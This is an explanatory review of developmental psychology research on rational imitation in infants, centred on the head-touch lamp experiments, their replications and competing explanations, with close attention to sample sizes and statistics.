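# Rational imitation and selective trust in children's social learning

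## What imitation is, and what it would mean to imitate by inference

Children learn from other people mainly by watching what they do and listening to what they say. Psychologists call this social learning, and children are selective about it. Infants in their second year copy some of the actions they see and ignore others. When two people give different names for the same object, preschoolers often side with the one who has been right before. This preference for one informant (a person who tells the child something) over another is called selective trust. Rational imitation is the corresponding idea that children copy an unusual action only when the circumstances of the demonstrator (the person performing it) do not explain why that person acted that way.

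Both ideas imply that very young children have some grasp of other people's reasons and knowledge. Many psychologists accept this. Others think attention, habit or the mechanics of an infant's body can produce the same behaviour, and much of the research is designed to tell these explanations apart.

The question has also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, including a dispute between the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel over children's imitation. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of human-written text, and in its plain form this training weights every piece equally, whoever wrote it. If children decide what to copy and believe based on how they interpret other people's reasons, their success may be a poor guide to what such training can achieve.

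### Imitation, emulation and mimicry

Suppose a two-year-old watches an adult open a box by pushing a stick under the lid and levering it up. If the child then levers up the lid with the stick, she has imitated the adult, because she has reproduced both the means and the result. If she pulls the lid off with her fingers, she has emulated the adult, because she has reached the same result by her own means. If she copies the adult's arm movement in the air, without caring whether the box opens, she has only mimicked the movement.

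Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, distinguishes mimicry, emulation and imitation by what the child attends to. In mimicry, the child attends to the adult's body but not to the adult's goal. In emulation, the child notices a change in the world, such as a jar coming open, and disregards the actions that caused it. In imitation, the child attends to both the actions and the goal. Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton (2018), in *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans*, define imitation differently, as any case in which seeing someone's movements causes the observer's body parts to move in the same way relative to one another. By their definition, the child who pumps her arm in the air is imitating.

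Emulation is not failed imitation, since a child who can lift the lid with their fingers doesn't need a stick. According to *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* (Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues, 2009), emulation has a poor reputation because an emulator learns only about the results of other people's actions, and researchers have doubted that a species could sustain much culture that way.

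Some behaviour fits none of the three descriptions neatly. Tomasello recounts an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something. The children often did what the adult had been trying to do. They could not have copied the result, since they never saw it, and they did not repeat the adult's unsuccessful movements.

When we call behaviour imitation, we also make a claim about its cause. Jones (2009) points out in *The development of imitation in infancy* that an observer sees only one person's behaviour matching another's, which can happen for many reasons. Newborns who watch an adult stick out a tongue often stick out their own, and many researchers took this for imitation. But newborns also stick out their tongues when someone touches their palm, when a small ball looms towards them and when they hear short passages of the overture to *The Barber of Seville*.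 Jones concludes that newborns stick out their tongues at anything that interests them, and that the match with the adult is probably a coincidence.

### Meltzoff's lamp

An experiment on imitation therefore has to rule out coincidence. *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* (Meltzoff, 1988) did so unusually well, and later researchers have reused its central task many times. Meltzoff tested whether 14-month-olds could remember an unfamiliar action for a week and then perform it for the first time. The common estimate was that children developed this ability at 18 to 24 months.

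Meltzoff tested 36 infants, 12 in each of three groups. In the imitation group, each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched an experimenter demonstrate six actions on six objects, with 20 seconds for each. Most of the actions were simple, such as pulling a toy apart or pressing a button that set off a beep. In the unusual one, the experimenter bent forward from the waist and touched his forehead to the translucent orange panel on top of a low box, and a bulb inside lit up. The infants could only watch. A week later they came back and had 20 seconds with each object. Eight of the 12 touched the panel with their foreheads, or leaned down and narrowly missed.

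None of the 24 infants in the other two groups did so. Infants in the baseline group met the experimenter in the first session but saw none of the objects, so their behavior showed how often infants produce each action unprompted. The other group controlled for a subtler problem, which *The Importance of Imitation for Theories of Social-Cognitive Development* (Meltzoff and Williamson, 2010) discusses. An infant who has seen an adult handle a box that lights up may find the box exciting, explore it more and hit on the right action by luck. So the experimenter handled the same objects for the same length of time but used different movements. For the lamp, he rested his hands on the sides of the box and operated the light with a hidden foot switch.

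The counts for all six actions show why these groups matter:

| Action | Baseline group (of 12) | Saw objects handled differently (of 12) | Saw the action (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the panel with the forehead | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pulling a toy apart | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Pressing a button | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Folding a hinged flap | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Shaking an egg | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Making a toy bear dance | 0 | 2 | 1 |

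Ten of the 12 infants who saw the button pressed went on to press it, which tied with pulling the toy apart for the highest rate in the study. That rate is not evidence of copying, because infants press buttons without being shown. Using the forehead is persuasive evidence of copying because infants who had not been shown the action did not do it.

Meltzoff was studying memory, and his experiment does not explain why an infant with two free hands would use her head. He suggested, while calling it speculation, that a strange act by an unfamiliar person may be easier to remember than a familiar act.

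### How to read an infant experiment

Most of the infant studies that followed share this design. Researchers randomly assign infants to conditions, which are versions of the procedure that ideally differ in one respect, and compare how many infants in each condition perform the action. A scorer watches the video and records whether each infant performed it. In Meltzoff's study, the scorer did not know which group an infant belonged to, and a second observer agreed with the scorer almost perfectly.

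Even a yes-or-no code involves choices. Meltzoff counted a near miss of up to about 10 centimetres as a yes, because infants in bulky clothes sometimes strained towards the panel but could not reach it. The time limit can also change the result. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, repeated the lamp task with 33 infants at home or in day care, after a delay of about ten minutes. Six infants used their heads within the first 20 seconds, too few to distinguish from the two who had done so before any demonstration. By the end of the response period, which averaged 53 seconds, 14 had done so, clearly more than at baseline.

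The larger difficulty is the small number of infants. They are hard to recruit and some drop out (five of Meltzoff's never returned for the second visit), so groups of 10 to 20 are common. If seven infants out of 14 copy an action, the rate is 50%, but each infant accounts for seven percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the result, runs from about 23% to 77%. For Meltzoff's eight out of 12, it runs from about 35% to 90%. His finding holds despite this imprecision only because none of the 24 comparison infants produced the action, which is hard to reconcile with a spontaneous rate much above 14%. Heimann and colleagues also ran the task in a laboratory, and across their two studies 29 of 63 infants copied the head touch, against two of 41 at baseline. That supports Meltzoff's basic result but suggests that his rate of two-thirds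 may have been too high.

Comparisons between two conditions are more fragile when some infants copy in both. Suppose seven of 14 infants copy in one condition and two of 14 in the other. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for counts this small, gives a probability of about 0.10 of a difference at least that extreme if the conditions made no difference, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one fewer infant had copied in the second condition, the probability would have been 0.03, and the result could have been published as an effect. Missing the threshold is also only weak evidence that the conditions made no difference. In Meltzoff's table, nine of 12 infants folded the flap after seeing it done, compared with nine of 24 who had not seen it, and he could say only that he would need more infants to settle whether they had copied.

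### Three claims about selective copying

Discussions of when and why children copy often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that copying varies with context, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Meltzoff and Williamson describe a study in which 15-month-olds were less likely to reproduce an adult's actions if she had looked at a wall while speaking than if she had looked at the child and spoken to the child directly.

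A more specific claim is that children's copying varies with the adult's reasons or reliability. Children would then copy an odd method more when nothing in the situation forced the adult to use it, or follow an informant more when she has been accurate in the past.

The most ambitious claim is that a child's copying tracks the adult's reasons because the child has worked out what those reasons were. Tomasello interprets the best-known follow-up to Meltzoff's experiment this way. It compared infants who saw an adult use her forehead while her hands were free with infants who saw her do so while her hands were occupied. He thinks the infants compare the means available to the adult with those available to themselves.

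The box and the stick show how copying can vary without any such reasoning. Suppose that for half the children a pane of glass stands between the adult and the box, with a hole wide enough for the stick but too narrow for her hand. The other half see no glass. All the children then get the box and the stick with nothing in the way, and those who saw the glass use the stick less often. Their copying fits the adult's reasons, since she needed the stick only when the glass was there. But if glare on the glass also gave these children a poor view of the stick, they would copy less because they had seen less, perhaps without considering the adult's reasons at all. A researcher could test this by adding a pane with the same glare and a hole big enough for a hand. Children who reason about the adult should then use the stick about as often as those who saw no glass, while children who were only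 hindered by the glare should still use it less.

Conversely, uniform copying does not prove that a child cannot infer reasons. A child may understand that the stick was unnecessary and use it anyway because she wants to do things the way the adult does them. Tomasello regards this wish to be like others as a major motive for children's copying.

Farmer and colleagues argue that infants learn to copy actions through general associative learning. They link the sight of an action with the movement that produces it, partly by watching their own hands and partly because parents copy their faces. If so, a child can match a movement without understanding anyone's mind. But a child who can match hundreds of movements still has to choose which one to perform, and inference might guide that choice even if it played no part in building the ability.

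### Bayes' rule

Researchers who think children do infer reasons often express the inference with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose that one box in five has a lid so tight that only a stick will open it. Adults know which boxes these are and use a stick on nine out of ten of them, but on only one in ten of the boxes that fingers can open. A child sees an adult use a stick on a new box and has to judge how likely it is that the box needs one.

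Out of 100 boxes, 20 need a stick, and adults use one on 18 of those. The other 80 do not, and adults use a stick on eight of them. That makes 26 boxes on which the child would see a stick, and 18 of the 26 need it, or 69%. Seeing the adult's choice has raised the probability from 20% to 69%. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis that the box needs a stick and D for the observation that the adult used one:

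P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / [P(D given H) × P(H) + P(D given not-H) × P(not-H)]

= (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior, P(H given D), is its probability afterward. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. The ratio of the two likelihoods (here 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one) determines how far the evidence shifts the belief.

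With the glass and its narrow hole back in place, the adult cannot get her hand to the lid. If she then uses the stick nine times in ten whichever sort of box it is, both likelihoods are 0.9, their ratio is one, and the posterior is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) = 0.2, the same as the prior. The glass accounts for her using the stick, so her using it is not evidence about which sort of box it is. A child who reasoned like this would have grounds to copy the stick when the adult's way was clear and little reason to when it was blocked. Much the same arithmetic applies to trust, where the hypothesis is "this person knows what things are called" and the evidence is the names she has given to familiar objects.

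A good match between the formula and children's behaviour would not settle the ambitious claim. Bayes' rule specifies what someone with these beliefs ought to conclude, but a child with a simple habit of copying adults whose way is clear would behave identically in both of these situations. The result also depends on the inputs. If the child had started out thinking that half of all boxes need a stick, the same observation would have taken her to 90%. A researcher who can choose the prior after seeing the data can make the rule fit a wide range of results. More informative tests measure the prior separately or predict what children will do in a situation they have not yet met.

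## The head-touch experiment: do infants copy only actions done for a reason?

Meltzoff's infants had both hands free, but most of them still touched the lamp with their foreheads. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király thought the infants may have assumed that the adult had some reason for using his head, because his hands had been free too. The three researchers tested this with an adult who had an obvious reason not to use her hands.

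### The principle of rational action

Their explanation rests on a theory that Gergely had developed with Gergely Csibra. According to the theory, infants use a principle of rational action, which is the assumption that an agent takes the most efficient means to its goal that the situation allows. This links the goal, the action and the constraints of the situation, so an observer who knows two of them can infer something about the third. If a woman wants to reach a gate and the path is flooded, you can predict that she will cross the grass instead. If you can't see the path but you watch her cross the grass to reach the gate, you can guess that something is wrong with the path. If she wades through the flood when the grass is dry, she probably wants something besides reaching the gate.

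*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) summarises the early evidence, which came from animations. Infants repeatedly watched a small circle reach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. The researchers then removed the rectangle, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, even though only the jump was familiar, but 6-month-olds did not. Psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the older infants seem to have expected the straight path.

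Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, point out that this requires rather little of an infant, who only has to notice that agents heading for a goal do not usually take detours. She need not understand why an agent would choose one route over another. An imitation task is more demanding because she has to use her understanding to decide what to do herself.

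The prediction for the lamp depends on whether the adult's hands are free when she lights it with her forehead. If they are, nothing visible stopped her from using one. Assuming she is efficient, using her head must have some advantage that the infant watching her doesn't know about. The infant's hands are also free, so the advantage should apply to her too, and she should use her head. If the adult is instead holding a blanket around herself with both hands, the blanket explains why she used her head. The infant has no blanket to hold, so she should use her hand, which is the easiest way to light the lamp.

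On this account, an infant copies an unusual action only if it made sense for the adult and the infant has no simpler option. Gergely and colleagues contrasted this with the views Meltzoff and Tomasello held at the time, which gave no reason to expect the blanket to affect whether infants copied the action.

### The original experiment

Gergely and colleagues recruited 30 infants aged 14 months and analysed data from 27, because three did not come back for the second visit. Their lamp differed slightly from Meltzoff's. In a pilot, the adult's head and hair had often hidden the light, so they mounted a round, touch-sensitive lamp on top of the box, where infants could see it come on.

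The adult told a colleague she was cold and asked for her blanket. In the hands-occupied condition, she wrapped it around her shoulders and held it closed with both hands. In the hands-free condition, she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands visible in front of her. In both conditions, she then leaned forward and lit the lamp with her forehead three times. A week later, the infants returned and had 20 seconds with the lamp. Two scorers who did not know which condition each infant had seen used Meltzoff's criterion, including his allowance for near misses.

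In the hands-free condition, nine of the 13 infants (69%) used their heads, compared with three of 14 (21%) in the hands-occupied condition. Later researchers cite these percentages from a 2002 journal article. The 2001 conference paper gives 75% and 27%, but those look like errors, since its test statistic and its total of 12 copiers both fit nine of 13 and three of 14.

All 27 infants also touched the lamp with their hands, so those who copied were adding the adult's method to their own. Nine of these 12 infants used a hand first, and it worked all nine times.

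That is awkward for the prediction, because an infant who has just lit the lamp by hand has good evidence that a hand is enough, and efficiency doesn't explain why she would then use her head. Gergely and colleagues suggested that these infants might have been trying to find out what the head was good for, to show the adult that they remembered her funny action, or to get her to do it again. The last two possibilities are social, and neither requires the infant to think the head is the better tool.

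Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the low rate of copying in the hands-occupied condition. Of the 11 infants who did not copy, six pointed at the adult when they got the lamp back, often smiling or giggling. These six seem to have remembered what she did a week earlier but used their hands anyway.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few infants. The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 91% for the hands-free rate and about 5% to 51% for the hands-occupied rate. The difference is 48 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 71. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02. If one fewer infant had copied in the hands-free condition, or one more in the hands-occupied condition, p would have been between 0.05 and 0.06. The infants also saw two other toys on the first visit, but the conference paper gives results only for the lamp.

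Several laboratories have since found the same contrast while testing explanations for it. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) reports that ten of 14 infants copied the adult when her hands were free and four of 14 when her hands were occupied. Heimann and colleagues cite rates of 65% and 24% from a 2013 study by Király and colleagues, and a significant difference in the same direction from Paulus and colleagues.

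### A different task and younger infants

One task with a lamp and a blanket is a narrow basis for a claim about how infants learn. Schwier and colleagues tested the same logic with different materials in 32 infants aged 12 months. An adult walked a toy dog up a path to the door of a cardboard house. The adult paused the dog at the door, moved its nose forward twice, backed it away and made it leap in through the chimney. The door was shut for half the infants, so the dog had to use the chimney, and wide open for the other half. Every infant then had two turns with the dog while the door was open.

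Thirteen of the 16 infants who had seen the open door put the dog down the chimney at least once, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen it shut. The difference is in the same direction as in the lamp experiment, although the kind of action and the obstacle were different.

These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Schwier and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect only differences in the predicted direction, and reported a probability of 0.03. A two-tailed exact test on the same counts gives about 0.07. The groups did not differ reliably on the first turn. Almost all of the difference came from the second turn, after the adult had repeated the demonstration, when it was large (a probability of 0.003). Perhaps 12-month-olds need to see the obstacle twice before they take it into account. The analysis also left out fifteen infants who started the experiment but were fussy,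 inattentive or uninterested, which is a lot for a final sample of 32.

With the lamp itself, 12-month-olds seem to need a more obvious constraint before they copy less. Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009), in *The Development of Rational Imitation in 9- and 12-Month-Old Infants*, showed infants videos of a person lighting a lamp with their head. The person's hands were free, holding a blanket, or visibly tied to the table. Most 12-month-olds copied the head touch when the hands were free, but they copied it less when the hands were tied. Holding a blanket did not reliably reduce copying. The 9-month-olds behaved the same way in all three conditions.

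Zmyj and colleagues conclude that 12-month-olds take a constraint into account only when it is explicit and the person has not chosen it. A person can let go of a blanket but can't untie her own hands, and the dog's locked door was also explicit and unchosen. This conclusion is plausible, but the results don't quite establish it. The rate with free hands differed reliably from the rate with tied hands but not from the rate with the blanket, which can happen even when the tied and blanket rates barely differ.

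The null result at 9 months can also be explained in more than one way. Infants that young may not reason about constraints in this task, even though 9-month-olds looked longer at the pointless jump in the animations. Or they may expect others to act efficiently but be unable to use that expectation when choosing their own movements.

### The same infants in both conditions

All of these experiments tested different infants in each condition. If the hands-free group happens to include more children who like to copy, the result will look like selective copying. Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), in *Fourteen-Month-Olds Adapt Their Imitative Behavior in Light of a Model's Constraints*, dealt with this by testing each infant in both conditions. Their sample of 82 infants, aged 14 months, was the largest among these studies.

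An infant who repeats an action in one condition may carry it over to the next, so the experiment used two actions. In one, the adult pressed a box with her forehead, with her hands free or wrapped in a blanket. In the other, she sat down on a box on the floor, with her hands free or holding a cardboard carton. Each infant saw one action in the hands-free condition and the other in the hands-occupied condition. One box lit up and the other played a melody. Infants had two turns with each box, immediately after the demonstration.

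Seventy infants gave usable data in both conditions. In the first 20 seconds, they copied the head touch on about 19% of turns when the adult's hands had been free and about 8% when they had not (p = 0.02). Chance differences between groups cannot easily explain this, because the same infants were in both conditions. Frustration with the boxes cannot easily explain it either, because infants turned them on by hand about equally often in both conditions (69% and 64% of turns).

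The order of the boxes mattered, however. The 40 infants who had the light first copied on 22.5% of turns in the hands-free condition and 5% in the other. The 30 who had the sound first copied on 13% and 12%, almost no difference. Gellén and Buttelmann suggest that sounds draw infants' attention away from the adult, or that infants explored the box with their hands to find where the sound came from. They proposed both explanations after seeing the result, and the study tested neither. If either is right, selective copying at 14 months is easy to disrupt.

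The first turn is the best comparison with earlier work because the infants had no experience of the procedure. Seven of 37 infants copied in the hands-free condition and one of 38 in the hands-occupied condition. Among those whose first task was the head touch with a light, the task closest to the original experiment, four of nine copied in the hands-free condition and none of 13 in the hands-occupied condition. The contrast therefore reappeared, but infants copied much less overall than in Gergely and colleagues' experiment.

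Gellén and Buttelmann took their design from a study of human-raised chimpanzees. The chimpanzees copied unusual actions on 37.5% of turns when the demonstrator's hands were free and on 18.8% when they were not, so the mechanism behind selective copying may not be unique to humans. However, in the hands-free condition, the infants copied more on the second turn than on the first, while the chimpanzees copied less, as one would expect if they had learned that using a hand was enough.

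### The experiments that found no difference

Heimann and colleagues expected to replicate the blanket effect but did not. Infants remembered and copied the head touch, but they were about as likely to do so whether the adult's hands had been visible or covered by a blanket. In the laboratory, 5 of 10 infants copied it when her hands had been visible and 10 of 20 when they had been covered. At home or in day care, the counts were 7 of 16 and 7 of 17. Across both experiments, the rates were 46.2% and 45.9%.

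These experiments are also small. The 95% interval for the combined difference runs from about 23 points in one direction to 24 in the other. This excludes an effect as large as the original 48 points under these conditions, but not one of 15 or 20. The laboratory experiment contributes little because it had only 10 infants in one condition. Heimann and colleagues deliberately put twice as many in the hands-covered condition, which they considered more important theoretically.

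Age is one possible reason for the discrepancy. The laboratory infants averaged 16.6 months, older than the infants in the positive studies that Heimann and colleagues reviewed. *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life* (Gellén and Buttelmann, 2019) reports that this selective copying fades as infants get older. But the infants tested at home or in day care averaged 13.3 months and showed no difference either.

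The adult's words and actions are a better candidate explanation. In Gergely and colleagues' experiment, the adult said she was cold before wrapping herself in a blanket. In Heimann and colleagues' experiments, she already had the blanket around her and gave no sign of being cold. An infant might not realise that a person sitting quietly under a blanket can't use her hands, and so wouldn't see why she used her head. This would fit the 12-month-olds who responded to tied hands but not to a blanket. However, Paulus and colleagues found the usual difference in the lamp task without having the adult pretend to be cold, so the cue cannot be essential in every version of the task.

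The infants tested at home or in day care had also explored the lamp for about 47 seconds before the demonstration, long enough to discover that a hand would light it. According to the principle of rational action, this should have made them less likely to believe that using the head had a hidden advantage, and so less likely to copy it when the adult's hands were free. The earlier exploration would not explain why 41% copied when the adult's hands were covered, about twice the original rate.

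### How big is the effect?

The table shows how many infants copied the unusual action in each experiment. For Gellén and Buttelmann, it includes only the first turn, when each infant had seen just one condition.

| Study | Age in months | Constraint on the adult | Copied, no constraint | Copied, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 14 | Holding a blanket | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
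| Schwier and colleagues | 12 | Locked door (toy dog) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Zmyj and colleagues | 12 | Hands tied to table | Majority | Reliably fewer |
| Zmyj and colleagues | 12 | Holding a blanket | Majority | No reliable difference |
| Zmyj and colleagues | 9 | Either of these | No difference | No difference |
| Beisert and colleagues | 14 | Holding a blanket | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
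| Gellén and Buttelmann | 14 | Holding a blanket or carton | 7 of 37 (19%) | 1 of 38 (3%) |
| Heimann and colleagues, laboratory | 16.6 | Blanket over hands | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Heimann and colleagues, home or day care | 13.3 | Blanket over hands | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Six experiments used both a lamp and a blanket and have known counts: the original, one by Beisert and colleagues, one by Király and colleagues, two by Heimann and colleagues, and the infants in Gellén and Buttelmann's study who began with the head touch and the light. A rough average, weighted by the size of each experiment, gives a difference of about 29 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 15 to 43. The effect is real and worth explaining, but it is well below the 48 points in the original experiment.

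Even 29 may be too high. Averaging the experiments makes sense only if they measure the same thing, which is doubtful because their results disagree. The average also includes only published work, and researchers who find no difference between two small groups of infants often don't publish, partly because journals often don't want the result. Király had also worked on the original experiment, so her experiment is not an independent check.

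A preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data, would avoid much of this. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* did this across many laboratories for another famous finding, that babies prefer a character who helps over one who hinders. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of the head-touch contrast. If the true difference is about 29 points, an experiment would need around 50 infants in each condition to have a good chance of detecting it. The original had 13 in one condition and 14 in the other.

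## Four explanations of infants' selective copying

When the adult in the head-touch experiment held a blanket around herself, she had a reason not to use her hands, her hands were no longer on the table, and she looked odd. Psychologists have based a separate explanation of the infants' behaviour on each of these changes. A fourth explanation is based on the fact that, in both conditions, the adult looked at the infant and was plainly showing her something.

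If infants evaluate the adult's reasons, their copying should depend on the constraint even when her posture, appearance and manner stay the same. In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely concede that the original version of this explanation, which Király and Gergely had helped devise, made the appeal to rationality "un-falsifiable". When infants used only their hands, researchers took this as evidence that infants choose efficient means, but they also took infants' inefficient use of their heads as evidence that infants assumed the adult had a hidden reason.

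The concession is slightly overstated, because equal copying in the two conditions, or more copying with the blanket, would have counted against the theory. But the hidden reason was an extra assumption that the original experiment could not have tested.

### Body posture

Motor resonance is activity in an observer's motor system while she watches someone else act. It tends to be stronger when she can perform the action herself. Researchers measure it in infants through the mu rhythm, electrical activity at the scalp that weakens when the motor system is active. *Why do infants imitate selectively?* (Langeloh, 2019) describes a study in which the mu rhythm of 14- to 16-month-olds weakened more when they watched another infant crawl than when they watched one walk. This response was closely related to their own crawling experience.

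Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Harold Bekkering from the original head-touch team, applied this idea to the lamp in 2011. A 14-month-old who leans down to a lamp puts her hands on the table to steady herself. An adult with free hands does the same, so her movement resembles the infant's own and produces strong resonance. An adult holding a blanket bends forward without that support, so the match is poorer and the infant is less likely to copy her. The infant links the movement with the object only if the action also has a noticeable effect, such as a light coming on.

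In the usual two conditions, the adult's hands are either available and on the table, or unavailable and off it. Paulus and colleagues added three conditions to separate the hands' availability from their position. The report's table follows the descriptions in Heimann and colleagues and in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*.

| Condition | The adult's hands | Free to use? | On the table? | Copying |
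|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | Resting beside the lamp | Yes | Yes | High |
| Hands occupied | Holding the blanket | No | No | Low |
| Balls | Resting on the table, a ball in each | No | Yes | High |
| Hands up | Held in the air | Yes | No | Low |
| Button | Under a blanket fastened with a large button | Yes | No | Low |

Copying followed the position of the hands in all five conditions. It followed their availability in only two.

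The three new conditions differ in how strongly they count against the idea that infants evaluate reasons. A ball is a weak constraint, because the adult could have put it down or pressed the lamp with it. She had also just been playing with the balls, so infants had seen that she could handle them freely.

The buttoned blanket is also ambiguous because the adult's hands were out of sight when she used her head. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, point out that infants may therefore have thought her hands were occupied. She had used her hands earlier, for example to move her chair, but infants might not have remembered this or connected it with the lamp. They also may not have known what a button does.

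The hands-up condition is harder to reconcile with the theory, since the adult's hands were empty and in plain view. If infants look for a hidden reason whenever someone ignores an easier method, they should have copied her. We could assume they thought she had some reason to keep her hands in the air, but then the theory would again fit any result.

Buttelmann and Zmyj were commenting on a companion paper by the same team, which used the buttoned blanket again. In one condition, the adult first touched the lamp with her hand and it stayed dark, then touched it with her head and it lit up. Infants had seen the hand fail, yet they copied the head touch less than in the hands-free condition. Buttelmann and Zmyj reply that the lamp was off when infants received it, so an infant who tried a hand first and saw no light may have decided that the lamp was broken. That is possible, but an infant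 who had followed the demonstration should have expected a hand touch to fail.

In a later experiment, Paulus's group mounted the lamp so that infants could lean forward without putting their hands on the table for balance. The difference in copying disappeared, as one would expect if posture had caused it. However, as with Heimann and colleagues' experiments, the sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

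Posture cannot be the whole explanation, because selective copying also appears when posture stays constant. In Schwier and colleagues' experiment, the adult moved the toy dog in the same way whether the door of the house was open or shut. In the videos that Zmyj and colleagues showed to 12-month-olds, the adult's hands were on the table whether they were free or tied down. According to Langeloh, 75% of infants copied the head touch when the hands were free and 25% when they were tied. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, add that it is hard to see why a lack of resonance would affect infants at 12 months but not at 9. Paulus could answer that 9-month-olds have too little control over the movement to resonate with it.

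Motor activity is also a problematic measure of familiarity. Langeloh cites a study in which the mu rhythm of 12-month-olds weakened more when someone did something unexpected with an object. If surprise also activates the motor system, an adult who uses her head when she has no need to could produce strong resonance because the infant expected her to use a hand.

### Attention

The unusual sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may distract infants from what she does with her head. Infants who take in less of the action will copy it less, regardless of what they think of her reasons. Miriam Beisert and colleagues tested this explanation in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* by making the blanket less distracting and the hands-free demonstration more distracting.

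In all four conditions, the adult played with the infant for five minutes, called the infant by name, said "Look what I am doing!" and lit the lamp with her forehead. In the familiarisation condition, she put on the blanket before the five minutes began and held it throughout, so she had to kick the ball instead of throwing it. By the time she used her head, the blanket was no longer new to the infant. In the distraction condition, her hands were free and she placed two boxes with red smiley faces on the table.

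These conditions reverse the usual predictions. Infants who consider the adult's reasons have had longer than usual to learn that she can't use her hands, so they should copy the head touch no more often than before. Infants who were distracted should now copy it more often. The smileys give the adult no reason to use her head, so they should reduce copying only if attention matters.

| Condition | Infants who copied |
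|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands free, with smileys | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Hands occupied | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands occupied, after familiarisation | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The increase from 29% to 73% is strong evidence by the standards of this literature (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.03). It also counts against motor resonance, because the adult's hands were still off the table when the infants were familiar with the blanket.

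The smileys provide much weaker evidence. Copying fell by 18 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 47-point drop to a 16-point rise, and the rate did not differ significantly from that in either original condition. (The paper gives probabilities of 0.18 for the comparison with hands free and 0.32 for hands occupied, but the counts imply that these are swapped.) Beisert and colleagues found a significant trend when they ranked the three conditions from hands free to smileys to hands occupied, but that trend depends mainly on the original difference between hands free and hands occupied.

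The publicity overstated the findings. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012) reports that copying "dropped considerably" with the smileys, and quotes Moritz Daum, who headed the research group, as saying that rational thinking "can be ruled out" at this age. One comparison between groups of 14 and 15 infants is not enough to rule it out.

The familiarisation result has another possible explanation. After watching an adult play for several minutes without her hands, infants may have stopped thinking that the blanket forced her to use her head. She could have put it down at any point, and kicking the ball may have looked like part of a game with a no-hands rule. Infants might then have copied the head touch because they thought she had chosen it. No one seems to have tested this, but tying the adult's hands would test it, because infants could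 not mistake that for a choice.

Beisert and colleagues did not measure attention directly. Later researchers tracked infants' eyes during the demonstration, and Langeloh reports that 14-month-olds spent about as long looking at the adult's head and torso when her hands were occupied as when they were free. Infants may not remember what they look at, so this finding weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it. Some infants in the original experiment pointed at the adult and giggled, which also counts against the explanation because they had apparently noticed the head touch.

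### Communication

When the adults in these experiments light a lamp, they usually also use communicative cues, which are signals such as eye contact and calling the infant's name that show the demonstration is meant for her. According to Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, infants take these cues to mean that they are about to see something new and worth learning.

Király and colleagues use this theory to explain why infants copy an inefficient action at all. An infant who has seen the cues tries to work out what the adult wants to teach her about the lamp. If the adult is holding a blanket, the infant learns that touching the lamp makes it light up. The blanket explains the use of the head, so there is nothing more to learn. If the adult's hands are free, nothing explains the head touch, and the infant concludes that people are supposed to touch this lamp with their heads.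 Learning to use cutlery is similar, because a child can see that fingers would be easier.

This explains why infants in the original experiment lit the lamp with a hand and then used their heads anyway. If they had learned both that the lamp needs touching and that one should use one's head, they had a reason to use both hand and head. Infants still need the principle of rational action to decide which parts of the demonstration the adult's circumstances explain, and communication gives them a reason to copy the rest.

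According to the theory, the blanket should matter only when the adult addresses the infant. Király and colleagues tested this with 69 infants aged 14 months. For half of them, the adult sat across the table, called the infant's name, complained of the cold, and made eye contact between head touches. The other infants played with a parent on the floor about two metres away. The adult came in without looking at them, sounded a buzzer to attract their attention, and lit the lamp with her head while they watched. Ten minutes later, all the infants had 20 seconds with the lamp.

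When the adult addressed the infants, 11 of 17 copied her if her hands were free and 4 of 17 if they were occupied. When she did not address them, 5 of 17 copied her if her hands were free and 8 of 18 if they were occupied. The difference between the hands-free and hands-occupied groups depended reliably on whether she addressed the infants (p = 0.012 as reported, or about 0.02 from a simple test on the counts). Infants in each group watched the adult for about as long, and they saw the same blanket and change in posture whether or not she addressed them, so neither attention nor posture readily explains why the difference disappeared when she did not.

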